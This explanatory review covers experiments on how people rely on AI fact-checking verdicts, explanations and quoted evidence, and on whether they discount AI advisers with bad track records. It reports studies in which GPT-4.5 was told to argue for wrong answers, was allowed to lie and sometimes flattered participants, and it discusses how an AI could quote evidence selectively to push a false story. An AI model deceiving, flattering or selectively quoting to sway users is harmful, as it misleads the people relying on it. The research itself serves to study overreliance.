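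People who opened a check believed false headlines about 29 points more often than people who didn't, even when ChatGPT had correctly called the headlines false. They were 16.6 points less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT had wrongly called false. In the sharing group, people who opened a check were 29 to 39 points more willing to share every type of headline, whatever ChatGPT's verdict.

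People decided for themselves when to open the checks, so the study can't show that opening them caused all these results. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that many had already made up their minds and wanted to confirm their opinion or see whether the AI was wrong. People with a favourable attitude to AI who opened the checks were also more likely to share the headlines, though attitudes to AI made little difference when everyone had to see the checks.

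Another possible explanation is that some people habitually clicked "Yes". The offer of help was a yes-or-no question, so these people would have opened the check and then also clicked "Yes" to believing or sharing the headline. This fits the split between people who opened nearly every check and people who opened very few. Habit can't be the full explanation, because people were less likely to believe the true headlines that ChatGPT called false, so some of them were evidently reading its replies.

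### Combining separate judgements

If people use an AI's verdict poorly, one option is not to show it to them. Berger and colleagues tested this with a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their shared answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's verdict. The people need to be good at judging the case, but not at judging the AI.

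The researchers applied the procedure to existing data by pairing up people who had answered without AI help. Across their ten datasets, it was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. For the headlines that ChatGPT had checked, the advantage was 3.0 points, with a 95% interval from −4.2 to 9.9, so the procedure was probably better but could have been worse. It required a second person for about 48% of the headlines.

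The 3-point advantage only made two people and an AI about as accurate as one person without AI. Because half of the headlines were true, accuracy equals 50% plus half of discernment, which gives about 70% for the control group and 67% for people who saw ChatGPT's checks. Adding the 3 points to 67% gives 70%, so with these headlines, keeping the judgements separate mainly prevented the AI from lowering accuracy.

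Berger and colleagues counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, which put ChatGPT's accuracy at 52% and made this a harsh test. This turned each "unsure" reply into a vote for the wrong answer. No working system could do that, since it would need the right answer in advance. It could leave those headlines to people and use the AI's vote only when ChatGPT answered "true" or "false", but the reanalysis doesn't show how well that would work.

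### Short credibility labels

Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, studied whether language models can stand in for human participants. For comparison, they used data from 522 Americans who had rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Of these, 278 saw the headlines without an assessment, and 244 saw them with an AI's label, on a scale that included "Inaccurate", "Unverified", "Somewhat Accurate" and "Accurate". Labels of one or two words avoid the rambling style of ChatGPT's replies.

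The labels raised the average rating by a small but statistically significant amount. They accounted for roughly 0.3% of the variation in ratings that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained (a partial eta squared of about 0.003). The labels' effect differed only slightly between liberals, moderates and conservatives, although people rated headlines that suited their own side about half a point higher than those that suited the other side.

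Hoq and Weninger don't separate true headlines from false ones, so their results can't show whether the labels improved discernment.

The small average may also hide larger changes in opposite directions. People's ratings rose or fell by different amounts from one headline to another, and GPT-5.2 reproduced this pattern well, with a correlation of 0.86, using only the headline, the label and a short description of each participant. We would expect this pattern if people raised their ratings after favourable labels and lowered them after unfavourable ones. It would be especially useful to know the effect of "Unverified", the label closest to ChatGPT's "unsure", but the published averages don't separate it from the others.

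## Evidence shown beside the AI's verdict

Participants in Danry and colleagues' study had no source besides the AI for the facts in its deceptive explanations. Someone told that a story about rats in a restaurant came from a tabloid with unnamed sources can't tell from the explanation whether it did. An encyclopedia passage or a quotation from a website would give them something to check the explanation against. Several experiments test whether people who have such source material are better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

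### Wikipedia passages and ChatGPT's explanations

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 people claims that other people had written to fool readers. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a collection based on Wikipedia, and each took at least two sentences from Wikipedia to check. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true, as "true" or "false". They judged each claim only once, so the study compares groups of participants rather than the same person's first and second ratings.

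The researchers put 16 people in each of five groups. One group saw only the claims. Another saw ten Wikipedia passages that a search program had picked for each claim, nearly 1,900 words in all. A third saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation, a fourth saw its arguments for both sides, and a fifth saw the passages together with the verdict and explanation. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, worked from the same passages. Its verdicts were right for 78% of the claims, compared with 59.5% without the passages.

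On average, the passages and the explanations helped equally. People were right 73% of the time with passages and 74% with explanations, compared with 59% with neither. Explanations were much quicker, at one minute per claim instead of two and a half. The averages look very different once the claims are split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right:

| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
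|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

The split is the same for every group, including people who never saw the verdict, so the top row shows that the claims ChatGPT got wrong were also harder for people.

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. The passages helped less than a correct explanation did, but they didn't lead people to the wrong answer.

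These figures are less certain than the reported p-values suggest. Each participant saw only four or five claims that ChatGPT got wrong, and the p-values match one-sided tests, which count a difference only in the expected direction. A two-sided test on the published averages gives p ≈ 0.10 for wrong explanations against no help (35% against 49%) and p ≈ 0.03 for wrong explanations against passages (35% against 54%). So the study shows fairly well that people with a wrong explanation did worse than people with passages, but only suggests that they did worse than people with no help.

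Participants who followed ChatGPT often wrote that its explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT called false the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

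The numbers don't establish Si and colleagues' conclusion that showing the passages and the explanation together may be redundant. If ChatGPT is right 78% of the time, the rates in the bottom row average out at about 77%, the highest of the five groups, but 16 people per group are far too few to confirm or rule out a four-point advantage. The bottom row does suggest that reading the evidence didn't fully protect people from a wrong verdict. They spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, slightly longer than people with passages alone, yet were right about only 43% of the claims ChatGPT got wrong. People with passages alone were right about 54%, a difference that chance could explain.

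### The same assistant with its verdict hidden

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues ran a larger test at Google DeepMind, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They trained a version of Google's Gemini model as an assistant that checks single sentences from chatbot answers, such as one saying that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilise algae. The assistant splits the sentence into factual claims, searches the web, selects word-for-word quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. Because it produces these parts separately, the researchers could show some and hide others.

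They also used the assistant's confidence to choose which sentences mattered most for the comparison. They ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining outputs that agreed with that verdict, so it ranged from 50% to 100%. Across 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people working without it were right 75.1% of the time. But when its confidence was low, people were right more often than the assistant. The researchers therefore proposed letting the AI decide alone when its confidence was high and passing the other sentences to people.

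The main results concern the 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. Its verdict was right for only 60.5% of them, so this is a severe test of showing people a verdict, and the results don't show what would happen with ordinary sentences.

The researchers compared ten groups of about 72 people. One group had no assistant but could search the web, unlike the unaided group in the ChatGPT study. Without seeing the assistant's verdicts, this group was right 71.3% of the time on sentences where the verdict was right, and 61.5% where it was wrong. People who saw the assistant's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 79.3% and 64.0% of the time. The evidence raised accuracy by eight percentage points where the assistant was right and did not detectably lower it where the assistant was wrong.

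Although the researchers detected no harm, the evidence could still have lowered accuracy by about five points. The margin of error on the second difference is about eight points either way, judging by the standard errors of similar comparisons in the study.

Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict to the quotations raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 45%, a figure calculated from the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. These participants saw the same quotations as the group whose accuracy did not suffer, and the researchers had warned them more than once that the assistant could be mistaken.

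Search results without the assistant's selected quotations made no difference, so selecting them was useful. People didn't have to look for the relevant lines themselves, and they could still draw their own conclusions.

The effect of showing the AI's confidence is less clear. Where the AI was wrong, people who saw its verdict and a confidence score did significantly worse than unaided people (p = 0.042), while people who saw only the verdict did not. This does not show that the score did the damage, because the two estimated effects could be almost identical and fall just on either side of the threshold for significance. People followed the AI slightly less when the full output included the score, whether the AI was right or wrong. It is more surprising that the score made so little difference, since on these sentences it put the AI's chance of being right at about 62% at most, and many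 people followed the AI anyway.

Showing evidence raised overall accuracy from 67.3% with no assistance to 73.3% (p = 0.023). But this was the best result among the nine kinds of assistance that the researchers compared with none, so it may be partly luck. Overall, showing evidence also wasn't significantly better than showing everything.

The benefit may also not last. In a later round that included many people who had practised the task, unaided accuracy on the low-confidence sentences rose to 74.1%. Showing evidence no longer helped, and showing the full output with a confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0%. People who can already find good evidence gain little from an assistant that finds it for them, but a wrong verdict can still mislead them.

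### Arguments for both sides

Showing people an opposing explanation can make them less likely to be misled by a wrong one. Si and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain both why a claim was true and why it was false, then showed people both explanations. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims that ChatGPT's ordinary explanation got wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on those it got right, because people now had to work out which argument to believe.

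Readers sometimes couldn't tell from the arguments alone which side was right. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. ChatGPT repeated that he was third in its supporting argument and ranked him fifth in its opposing one. Nothing in either argument shows which rank is correct. A reader with the relevant Wikipedia passage could have checked his rank quickly.

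In 42% of their comments, participants said they had compared the strength of the two arguments. In another 27%, both arguments supported the same side because ChatGPT could not or did not argue for the other one. Participants sensibly took this as a sign of which side was right. A better model would probably manage to argue for both sides, and so remove one reason the method worked.

Jain and colleagues tried something similar by showing participants two complete outputs, one for each verdict. Participants did about as well as unaided people, whether the AI's usual verdict was right or wrong. The researchers note that participants may have ignored the outputs because this version had twice as much text as any other. They also note that they hadn't trained the model to argue for both sides.

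A related method did better on other kinds of questions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, on 191 questions where the AI had low confidence. The questions ranged from graduate-level science to whether someone was lying. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were right and by 5.3 points where they were wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance.

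Suggesting the two most likely answers is useful when a question has many possible answers, because it rules out most of them. A true-or-false statement has only two possible answers, so the reader learns nothing from seeing both and has to rely entirely on the arguments. This may be why the method helped more with exam questions than with fact-checking.

### Verdict explanations and uncertainty explanations

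*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gave all 208 participants access to evidence and varied the explanation instead. Each participant saw eight claims from DRUID, a collection of claims from fact-checking websites with related documents. With each claim, they saw an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened the documents the AI had used. The verdict was right for half of the claims, and the AI's certainty was above 50% for half.

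The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One group read why the evidence supports the AI's conclusion (verdict explanations). Another read which phrases in the evidence agree or conflict with the claim, and how each raised or lowered the AI's certainty (uncertainty explanations). The control group read a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage.

One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The AI called this false, with 31% certainty. According to the verdict explanation, the claim came from a misquotation, and the original text stated that a windmill on a good site could generate the energy used to build it in three years or less. The uncertainty explanation listed one phrase that contradicted the claim and two that matched parts of it, and gave the matches as the reason the AI was less certain.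 Some participants found uncertainty explanations like this one contradictory or confusing.

For each claim, people chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. They used the prediction 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The kind of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's predictions, whether right or wrong (p = 0.164). People used 36% of the wrong predictions in the control group, 39% in the group with verdict explanations and 32% in the group with uncertainty explanations. Yet they rated verdict explanations (3.9 out of 5) and uncertainty explanations (3.8) as more helpful than the bare restatement shown to the control group (3.3).

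Warren and colleagues say the explanations helped without increasing overreliance because people could compare them with the evidence, and because the explanations quoted the evidence closely enough for mistakes to stand out. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

The explanations also reduced how much people read. In the control group, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% of those who saw uncertainty explanations and 57% of those who saw verdict explanations. An explanation can help by reducing reading even if it doesn't change anyone's decision, but it also meant that some people checked less.

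However, the experiment can't show that the evidence prevented overreliance, because every group had evidence. Testing that would require another group that saw the explanations without the documents. The control group also saw the AI's verdict, but the comparison group in the ChatGPT study did not, so that study's 14-point drop in accuracy after wrong explanations included the effect of the verdict itself.

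People used 63% of the predictions displayed with high certainty, compared with 47% of those displayed with low certainty. They can evidently take a percentage into account when it varies from claim to claim, whereas the low-confidence sentences in the DeepMind study gave people little variation to notice. But there were only two claims for each combination of certainty and correctness, so some of the gap may come from the claims themselves.

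Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less. The paper's results are inconsistent on whether they also followed the AI's predictions more often. The correlation between trust and following the predictions is positive across all participants (0.43) but negative within each of the three groups. Average trust was so similar in the three groups that these results are very unlikely to both be right, and the most likely cause is a mistake in the signs.

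### Checking facts that an AI took from an article

Researchers and lawyers increasingly use AI to pull facts out of documents, then check the results by hand. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) simulated this task with three articles about conserving threatened species. For each article, an AI filled in five fields, such as the study's location and main finding. The team replaced some of the answers with false ones that they had asked the AI to make plausible, so that on average 30% of the answers were wrong.

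In one study, 162 people each had one of three kinds of help in judging whether answers were correct. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer, and a third saw an AI's explanation. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, at 86% with the article, 83% with the paragraphs and 81% with the explanation. But people accepted 86.5% of the answers when they had the explanation, compared with 71.5% with the article and 64.7% with the paragraphs.

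The paper gives the accuracy on wrong answers only in a graph, but it can be worked out from these figures. If r is the share of right answers that people accepted and w the share of wrong ones, then

acceptance = 0.7r + 0.3w

accuracy = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − w)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.6w − 0.3. For the explanation group, the difference between acceptance and accuracy is 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, so w is about 0.60. The same calculation for the other groups gives the first two rows of this table:

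| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 46 | 33 | 25 |

People shown an explanation accepted nearly all of the AI's right answers but missed more than half of its errors. People shown three paragraphs missed a fifth of the errors and were quicker than those shown the full article.

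The design made it especially hard for the explanation group to catch errors. The researchers told these participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, they had instructed that AI to justify the answer, right or wrong. It sometimes said that a wrong answer was wrong anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations. In all other cases, participants saw what looked like a second opinion supporting the answer. They had good reason to trust it and no article to compare it with. The result is a fair warning about replacing evidence with explanations, but it is weaker evidence of how people would respond to an AI that really checks the answer, or to explanations they can compare with the source.

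The explanation also made people trust the AI that had filled in the fields more, as people who miss errors naturally think an AI makes few of them. People shown the explanation rated their trust at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the group shown the article and 4.3 in the group shown paragraphs, although the AI's error rate was the same for every group.

### How accurate the AI has to be

In all three studies that compare source material with an AI's explanation, people with the explanation did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Which kind of help gives higher accuracy overall therefore depends on how often the AI is right. The two are equal when the AI's accuracy is

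break-even accuracy = loss when wrong / (loss when wrong + gain when right)

where the loss and the gain are what people lose and gain by having the explanation instead of source material alone. In the ChatGPT study, the explanation cost people 19 points when it was wrong (54 − 35) and gained them 8 when it was right (87 − 79), so the break-even accuracy is 19/27, or about 70%. The source material below consists of passages or quotations that a program had selected.

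| Study | AI right: source / explanation | AI wrong: source / explanation | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 79% / 87% | 54% / 35% | 70% |
| Jain and colleagues | 79% / 86% | 64% / 45% | 74% |
| Irons and colleagues | 84% / 98% | 81% / 40% | 74% |

The close agreement is partly luck, since each figure has a wide margin of error and the studies used different tasks. In the DeepMind study, people who saw the explanation also saw the quotations. Still, the table helps explain the averages. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, close to its break-even point, and people did about as well with its explanations as with the passages. The species answers were right 70% of the time, and people did slightly worse with the explanations.

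A current chatbot answering ordinary questions is probably right more than three-quarters of the time. If readers respond to it as these participants did, its explanations will give them more right answers on average than selected passages would, and in less time. Passages may still be preferable if the few errors do more harm than the many right answers do good, as they could for somebody checking a drug dose. Also, a person who almost always follows an AI that is almost always right adds nothing as a check on it.

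### Why some explanations did harm and others didn't

To explain overreliance, Helena Vasconcelos and five co-authors proposed in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they would gain, and follow the AI when checking isn't worth it. If so, people should check more when evidence is easy to reach and when mistakes have serious consequences.

The results fit the first prediction well. Warren and colleagues report that in the experiment with the AI called Theta, people clicked on at least one linked source only 22 to 28% of the time. When the evidence was in the same window, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim. Convenience may not be the whole reason, since these participants were explicitly doing fact-checking. In a trial of an earlier version of the task, people read the evidence so closely that they ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question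 and added a time limit to draw attention back to the AI.

The species study is also consistent with this. When the answer was a place or a technology, which is easy to check, the kind of help made little difference to accuracy. Accuracy differed more for lists and summaries, which take more work to verify. People with an AI explanation were especially likely to accept these.

The second prediction did not hold in the DeepMind study. Jain and colleagues repeated three of their conditions with a bonus that doubled people's hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. The bonus may have been a weak incentive, because 80% was well above the average score on the low-confidence sentences, but it did raise unaided people's accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong from 61% to 67%. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unaided people on those sentences.

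The people who saw the full output didn't save time either, since every form of assistance in that study made people slower than working alone. Effort seems to explain whether people open the evidence better than what they conclude from it. Someone who has read a confident argument may look for confirmation in the quotations and find it, where another reader would have found them inconclusive.

The other studies give little support for another suggestion, that explanations are safer when they quote the evidence. The explanations in the DeepMind study cited numbered quotations shown on the same screen and did substantial harm. In the ChatGPT study, people mentioned quotations as a reason for believing wrong explanations. A quotation makes an error easier to find for a reader who looks it up, but it also makes the explanation look as if someone has already checked it.

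The results may conflict less than they appear to. In the DeepMind study, people who saw only a wrong verdict were right at least 53% of the time, judging by the regression, and people who also saw the quotations and reasoning were right about 45% of the time. Adding the explanation and evidence therefore lowered accuracy by eight percentage points or more. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people used wrong predictions 4 points more often with a verdict explanation than without. Each participant saw only four wrong predictions, so the margin of error on that difference is at least eight points. The true effect could be anywhere from about −4 to +12 points, which includes the harm found in the DeepMind study.

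The researchers recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting a medium effect by statistical convention. The lack of a significant result is therefore good evidence against a large effect of explanations, but poor evidence against a small one. To show that explanations were harmless, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand how much harm was too small to matter, then recruit enough people to rule out anything greater.

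The answer options may also have kept overreliance low. Participants who were unsure about a prediction could choose to do more research instead of committing to an answer. In the other studies, participants had to say whether the statement was true or could skip it only as a last resort. People also chose more research for 27% of the correct predictions, so part of their resistance to incorrect ones was reluctance to commit.

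### Selectively quoted evidence

The benefits of evidence depend on who selects it. Warren and colleagues warn that an AI could push a false story by picking out favourable quotations or taking them out of context. Their own windmill example shows that this can easily happen unintentionally. The uncertainty explanation quoted the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" as agreeing with the claim, but they come from a sentence denying that a professor had said this. Readers who relied on the quotation without opening the document would mistake a denial for support.

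Genuine quotations can still give a misleading picture of the evidence. The DeepMind assistant could quote only text that appeared in its search results. The researchers told participants this and warned them that the text might still be insufficient or irrelevant. The evidence probably did little harm in that experiment because the assistant had learned to look for information on both sides of each claim. When its verdict was wrong, it had often misjudged a fair selection of evidence, and a person who saw the same evidence could judge it better. None of these experiments tested an AI that set out to deceive people, which would choose quotations to fit its verdict.

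Readers would also have trouble judging such quotations by their source. Warren and colleagues removed the sources' names so that people's opinions of the sources wouldn't affect the results, and many participants said it was hard to trust the evidence without the names. Some tried to guess its quality from the style. Several treated statistics as a sign of reliability, but anyone who wants to mislead can easily find a true statistic that supports a false conclusion.

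An explanation doesn't necessarily reveal how the AI chose its evidence. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the process that led the model to its verdict. The model may therefore have chosen the quotations in its explanation to fit a verdict it had already reached.

Evidence can be incomplete even when it isn't selected to mislead. In the ChatGPT study, the ten passages lacked some of the necessary evidence for 18.5% of the claims, and both ChatGPT and the participants were less accurate on those claims. One participant looked for evidence that the Bee Gees had gone on tour eleven times, found only a couple of tours in the passages, and judged the false claim true.

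Giving readers the whole document is the most direct protection against omissions, because they can check what surrounds a quotation. In the species study, people with the full article judged lists and summaries more accurately than people with an AI explanation did. They also seemed to do better on these than people with three paragraphs, although that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The articles were written for the general public, and people with the full article needed 13 seconds longer per correct judgement than people with the paragraphs. Reading around every quotation in a long technical report would take far more time.

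## Whether people stop following an AI that is always wrong

A reader who can't check an AI's verdict may still have reason to doubt it, however well the AI argues, if they know its earlier verdicts were wrong. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people become more sceptical of an AI that keeps giving wrong answers, and whether they can do so without seeing the correct ones. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation did become more sceptical. Among those who didn't see it, an AI that had been wrong every time was about as persuasive as one that had been right every time.

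### A track record in four conversations

Each participant first answered 30 two-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. Half of the questions were about physics, and the rest were about probability, logic and general facts. One was whether a bathtub full to the brim will overflow when a block of ice floating in it melts (it won't). The researchers wanted questions that people often get wrong, and in a trial run 90 students averaged 47% accuracy, about what they would get by guessing.

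The participant then discussed five of these questions by text message with "an advisor", which in the early experiments was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. After each conversation, the participant answered the question again.

The first four conversations established the AI's track record. It was right in all four for one group, in two for another and in none for the third. In every group, it agreed with each participant's original answers twice and disagreed twice. To make this possible, the researchers chose two questions that each participant had answered correctly and two that they had answered incorrectly. The AI that was always right supported participants' correct answers and disputed their mistakes, and the one that was always wrong did the opposite. In the fifth conversation, the AI disagreed with every participant,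 so the switch rate in that conversation shows how much influence it still had.

### With and without the correct answers

In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students saw the correct answer after each conversation with an AI. In the fifth conversation, 95% of those whose AI had always been right switched to its answer, compared with 80% of those whose AI had been right half the time and 61% of those whose AI had always been wrong. Among these switching rates, only the difference between the always-right and always-wrong groups was statistically significant.

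The groups had already diverged during the first four conversations. When the always-right AI disagreed with people, the share who switched rose from 80% in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth. For the always-wrong AI, the share fell from 56% to 35%, then jumped to 61% in the fifth. This was probably because the question was harder for them, not because they trusted the AI again. Participants had answered the earlier questions with great confidence, while the fifth was one of those they were least sure about.

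On a question like that, following an AI with a bad record isn't necessarily foolish. Someone who can only guess should follow the AI if she thinks it is right more than half of the time, and her estimate will depend on what she believed before the experiment as well as on the four errors. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use a standard formula for combining the two:

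estimated accuracy = (S × prior estimate + right answers seen) / (S + all answers seen)

S is the number of past observations her prior estimate counts as. Suppose she starts out thinking the AI is right 90% of the time. If S is 10, four errors lower her estimate to 9/14, or 64%, and she should still follow the AI. If S is 2, they lower it to 1.8/6, or 30%, and she should keep her own answer. Some of the 61% may therefore have noticed the errors and still reasonably expected the AI to do better than a guess.

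Other participants may hardly have changed their opinion of the AI. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each saw thirty AI answers on grammar, travel planning and pictures. After each answer, they learned whether the AI had been right, then used a slider to estimate how likely it was to be right in future. They gave exactly the same estimate as before 67.3% of the time. On average, their estimates moved about half as far as the formula implies, but the estimates that changed moved about 95% as far. Leaving out the unchanged estimates necessarily raises this figure, and someone who leaves the slider in place may still have changed their mind slightly. Even so, a group's trust may decline gradually because a few people revise their opinion sharply while most keep theirs the same.

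Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with another 128 students, who never saw the correct answers. In the fifth conversation, 90% switched when the AI had always been right, 88% when it had been right half the time, and 89% when it had always been wrong. The switching rate also didn't change systematically over the first four conversations.

This experiment made it especially hard to learn whether the AI was reliable, because the AI that was always right and the one that was always wrong each disagreed with the students half of the time. Normally, a person who knows a subject fairly well can judge an adviser by how often it agrees with her. If she gets 80% of two-choice questions right, an AI that is always right will disagree with her on 20% of them, and one that is always wrong will disagree on 80%. Fixing the rate at half was a sensible way to isolate the effect of feedback, but people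 who are usually right might notice a bad AI more easily than these students did.

There is some evidence that people can learn from errors they recognise by themselves. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while chatting with either the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person. Their chat partner argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The share of people who gave Claude's answer fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question when it argued for wrong answers, but did not fall significantly when it argued for right ones.

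Participants who had earlier stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer while Claude argued against it gave the answer Claude argued for 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same difference did not appear with human persuaders, as it should have if people who know more were simply harder to persuade throughout. A decline of 1.6 points per question would come to only about six points over four conversations, which Experiment 2 was too small to detect, so people may learn slowly without feedback rather than not at all.

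### Why the switch rates differ so much

Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so the students could have differed in motivation or in their attitude to AI. Experiment 3 removed this problem by randomly deciding which of its 420 students would see the correct answers. Instead of a conversation, about half of all the students got only a hint, a message from "the LLM Assistant" that presented an answer as correct, whether or not it was. The message gave no reason, and students couldn't reply. Experiment 3 left out the AI that was right half the time.

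The last question was also different because it was the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The AI therefore always argued for a wrong answer on this question, and everyone who switched gave up a correct one.

The table shows how many people switched on the last question in each of these experiments. The chance baseline is the estimated share who would have switched without any advice.

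| Experiment | Advice | Correct answers shown | Confidence beforehand | Chance baseline | Switched: AI always right before | Switched: AI always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conversation | Yes | 21% | 40% | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | Conversation | No | 23% | 39% | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Conversation | Yes | 95% | 3% | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | Conversation | No | 95% | 3% | 38% | 48% |
| 3 | Bare hint | Yes | 95% | 3% | 25% | 6% |
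| 3 | Bare hint | No | 95% | 3% | 19% | 16% |

The always-wrong AI seems to have had about as much influence in Experiment 1 as in Experiment 3, after subtracting the success expected by chance. When people saw the correct answers, its success rate was 61% in Experiment 1 (21 points above chance) and 21% in Experiment 3 (18 points above chance). When they didn't see the correct answers, the rates were 89% (50 points above chance) and 48% (45 points above chance). The raw rates were much higher in Experiment 1, but about 40% of the unsure students in that experiment might have switched anyway.

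Subtracting the baseline is also an imperfect correction, because an adviser can add at most 60 points to a baseline of 40%. The always-wrong AI produced 35% of the largest possible increase in Experiment 1 and 19% in Experiment 3, so confidence probably does protect people somewhat. In all four experiments, people were also harder to persuade on questions they had answered more confidently.

For the same reason, the high switch rates in Experiments 1 and 2 are weak evidence of how often an AI could talk people out of something they firmly believe. Experiment 3 provides better evidence, since 48% of these students gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of, after talking to an AI that had been wrong in every earlier conversation.

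Experiment 3 supports the earlier result on feedback. Among students who talked to the AI without seeing the correct answers, slightly more switched when it had always been wrong (48%) than when it had always been right (38%), but chance could easily explain the difference. Across Experiments 2 and 3 combined, changes in confidence without feedback differed by about one point between the always-right and always-wrong AIs, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 10 points in favour of the always-wrong AI to 8 in favour of the always-right one. With feedback, the always-right AI led by more than 30 points in both Experiments 1 and 3. Students without feedback may have learned a little, but far less than students with feedback.

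Feedback may not have fully removed the always-wrong AI's influence. Jones and colleagues report that the share of people who switched, 21%, was not significantly above chance (p = 0.067), but people's confidence still moved an average of 24 points toward the AI's answer. Regression to the mean probably explains part of this shift, since the researchers had selected each person's most confident correct answer. A bare hint from an AI with the same bad record moved confidence by only 9 points, which suggests the conversation itself still had an effect.

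The choice of questions also affected how well the AI could argue. Two questions made up a quarter of the final questions in Experiment 3. One asked whether there are more legal chess positions or atoms in the universe. The other described a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and asked when the jar was half full. The correct answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of the conversations. Across the experiments, the AI models persuaded 71% of the people who disagreed with them when the models held their position, and 8% when the models conceded. The AI might have persuaded more people in Experiment 3 if its false answer had been easier to defend.

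### Learning about an adviser or about a signal

People might follow an AI with a good record because they have come to trust it as they would a colleague, or only because they have learned that its answers tend to be right. Psychologists call the reliability of such a signal its cue validity. If people learn only this reliability, a good record should increase the influence of a bare hint as much as that of a conversation. The conversational AI should benefit more from a good record if conversation builds a relationship.

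With feedback, the gap between the always-right and always-wrong AI was 46 percentage points in conversation and 19 for hints. The researchers' main test compared odds instead, and did not find a significant difference between the two effects (p = 0.57). The odds of switching were about 7.6 times as high for the always-right AI as for the always-wrong one in conversation, and about 5.2 times as high for hints.

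Jones and colleagues reasonably say that this is consistent with the cue-validity account, but the evidence is weak. The estimates are uncertain enough that the effect of a good record could be several times greater in conversation than for hints. When they compared changes in confidence, which was not part of their registered plan, the effect of a good record was 37 points in conversation and 18 for hints, a difference that was just significant (p = 0.049).

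*Learning to Trust* (2026) gives separate evidence that people can learn how informative a signal is without any conversation. Participants saw only how confident an AI claimed to be in an answer, judged whether the answer was right, and immediately learned whether their judgement was correct. Their judgements became more accurate with practice.

An AI that is always wrong is useful when there are only two answers, because you can pick the other one. Experiment 3 doesn't show whether anyone did this. The AI disagreed with everyone on the last question, so people who had learned to do the opposite of its advice would have kept their answers, as would people who had learned to ignore it. To distinguish the two, the researchers would have to test whether people abandon an answer because an always-wrong AI agrees with it.

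Conversation also had an effect separate from what people learned from the AI's record. Overall, 42% of people switched after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint. To find out why, the researchers had a language model label the tactics in the transcripts. The odds of persuasion were about 2.5 times as high when the AI flattered people in its first message, even after adjusting for how people had opened the conversation. The researchers did not randomly assign the flattery, so it may not have caused the difference. Flattery also seems unlikely to be the main source of the AI's influence, because the newer GPT-5 was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of comparable conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5.

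### Human advisers with the same record

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with other participants as advisers. The researchers recruited American adults through Prolific and didn't tell them whether their adviser was a person or an AI. Everyone who received advice saw the correct answers. The adviser had been right in either all or half of the four earlier conversations. The last question was one that people had answered with about 90% confidence, whether they were right or wrong.

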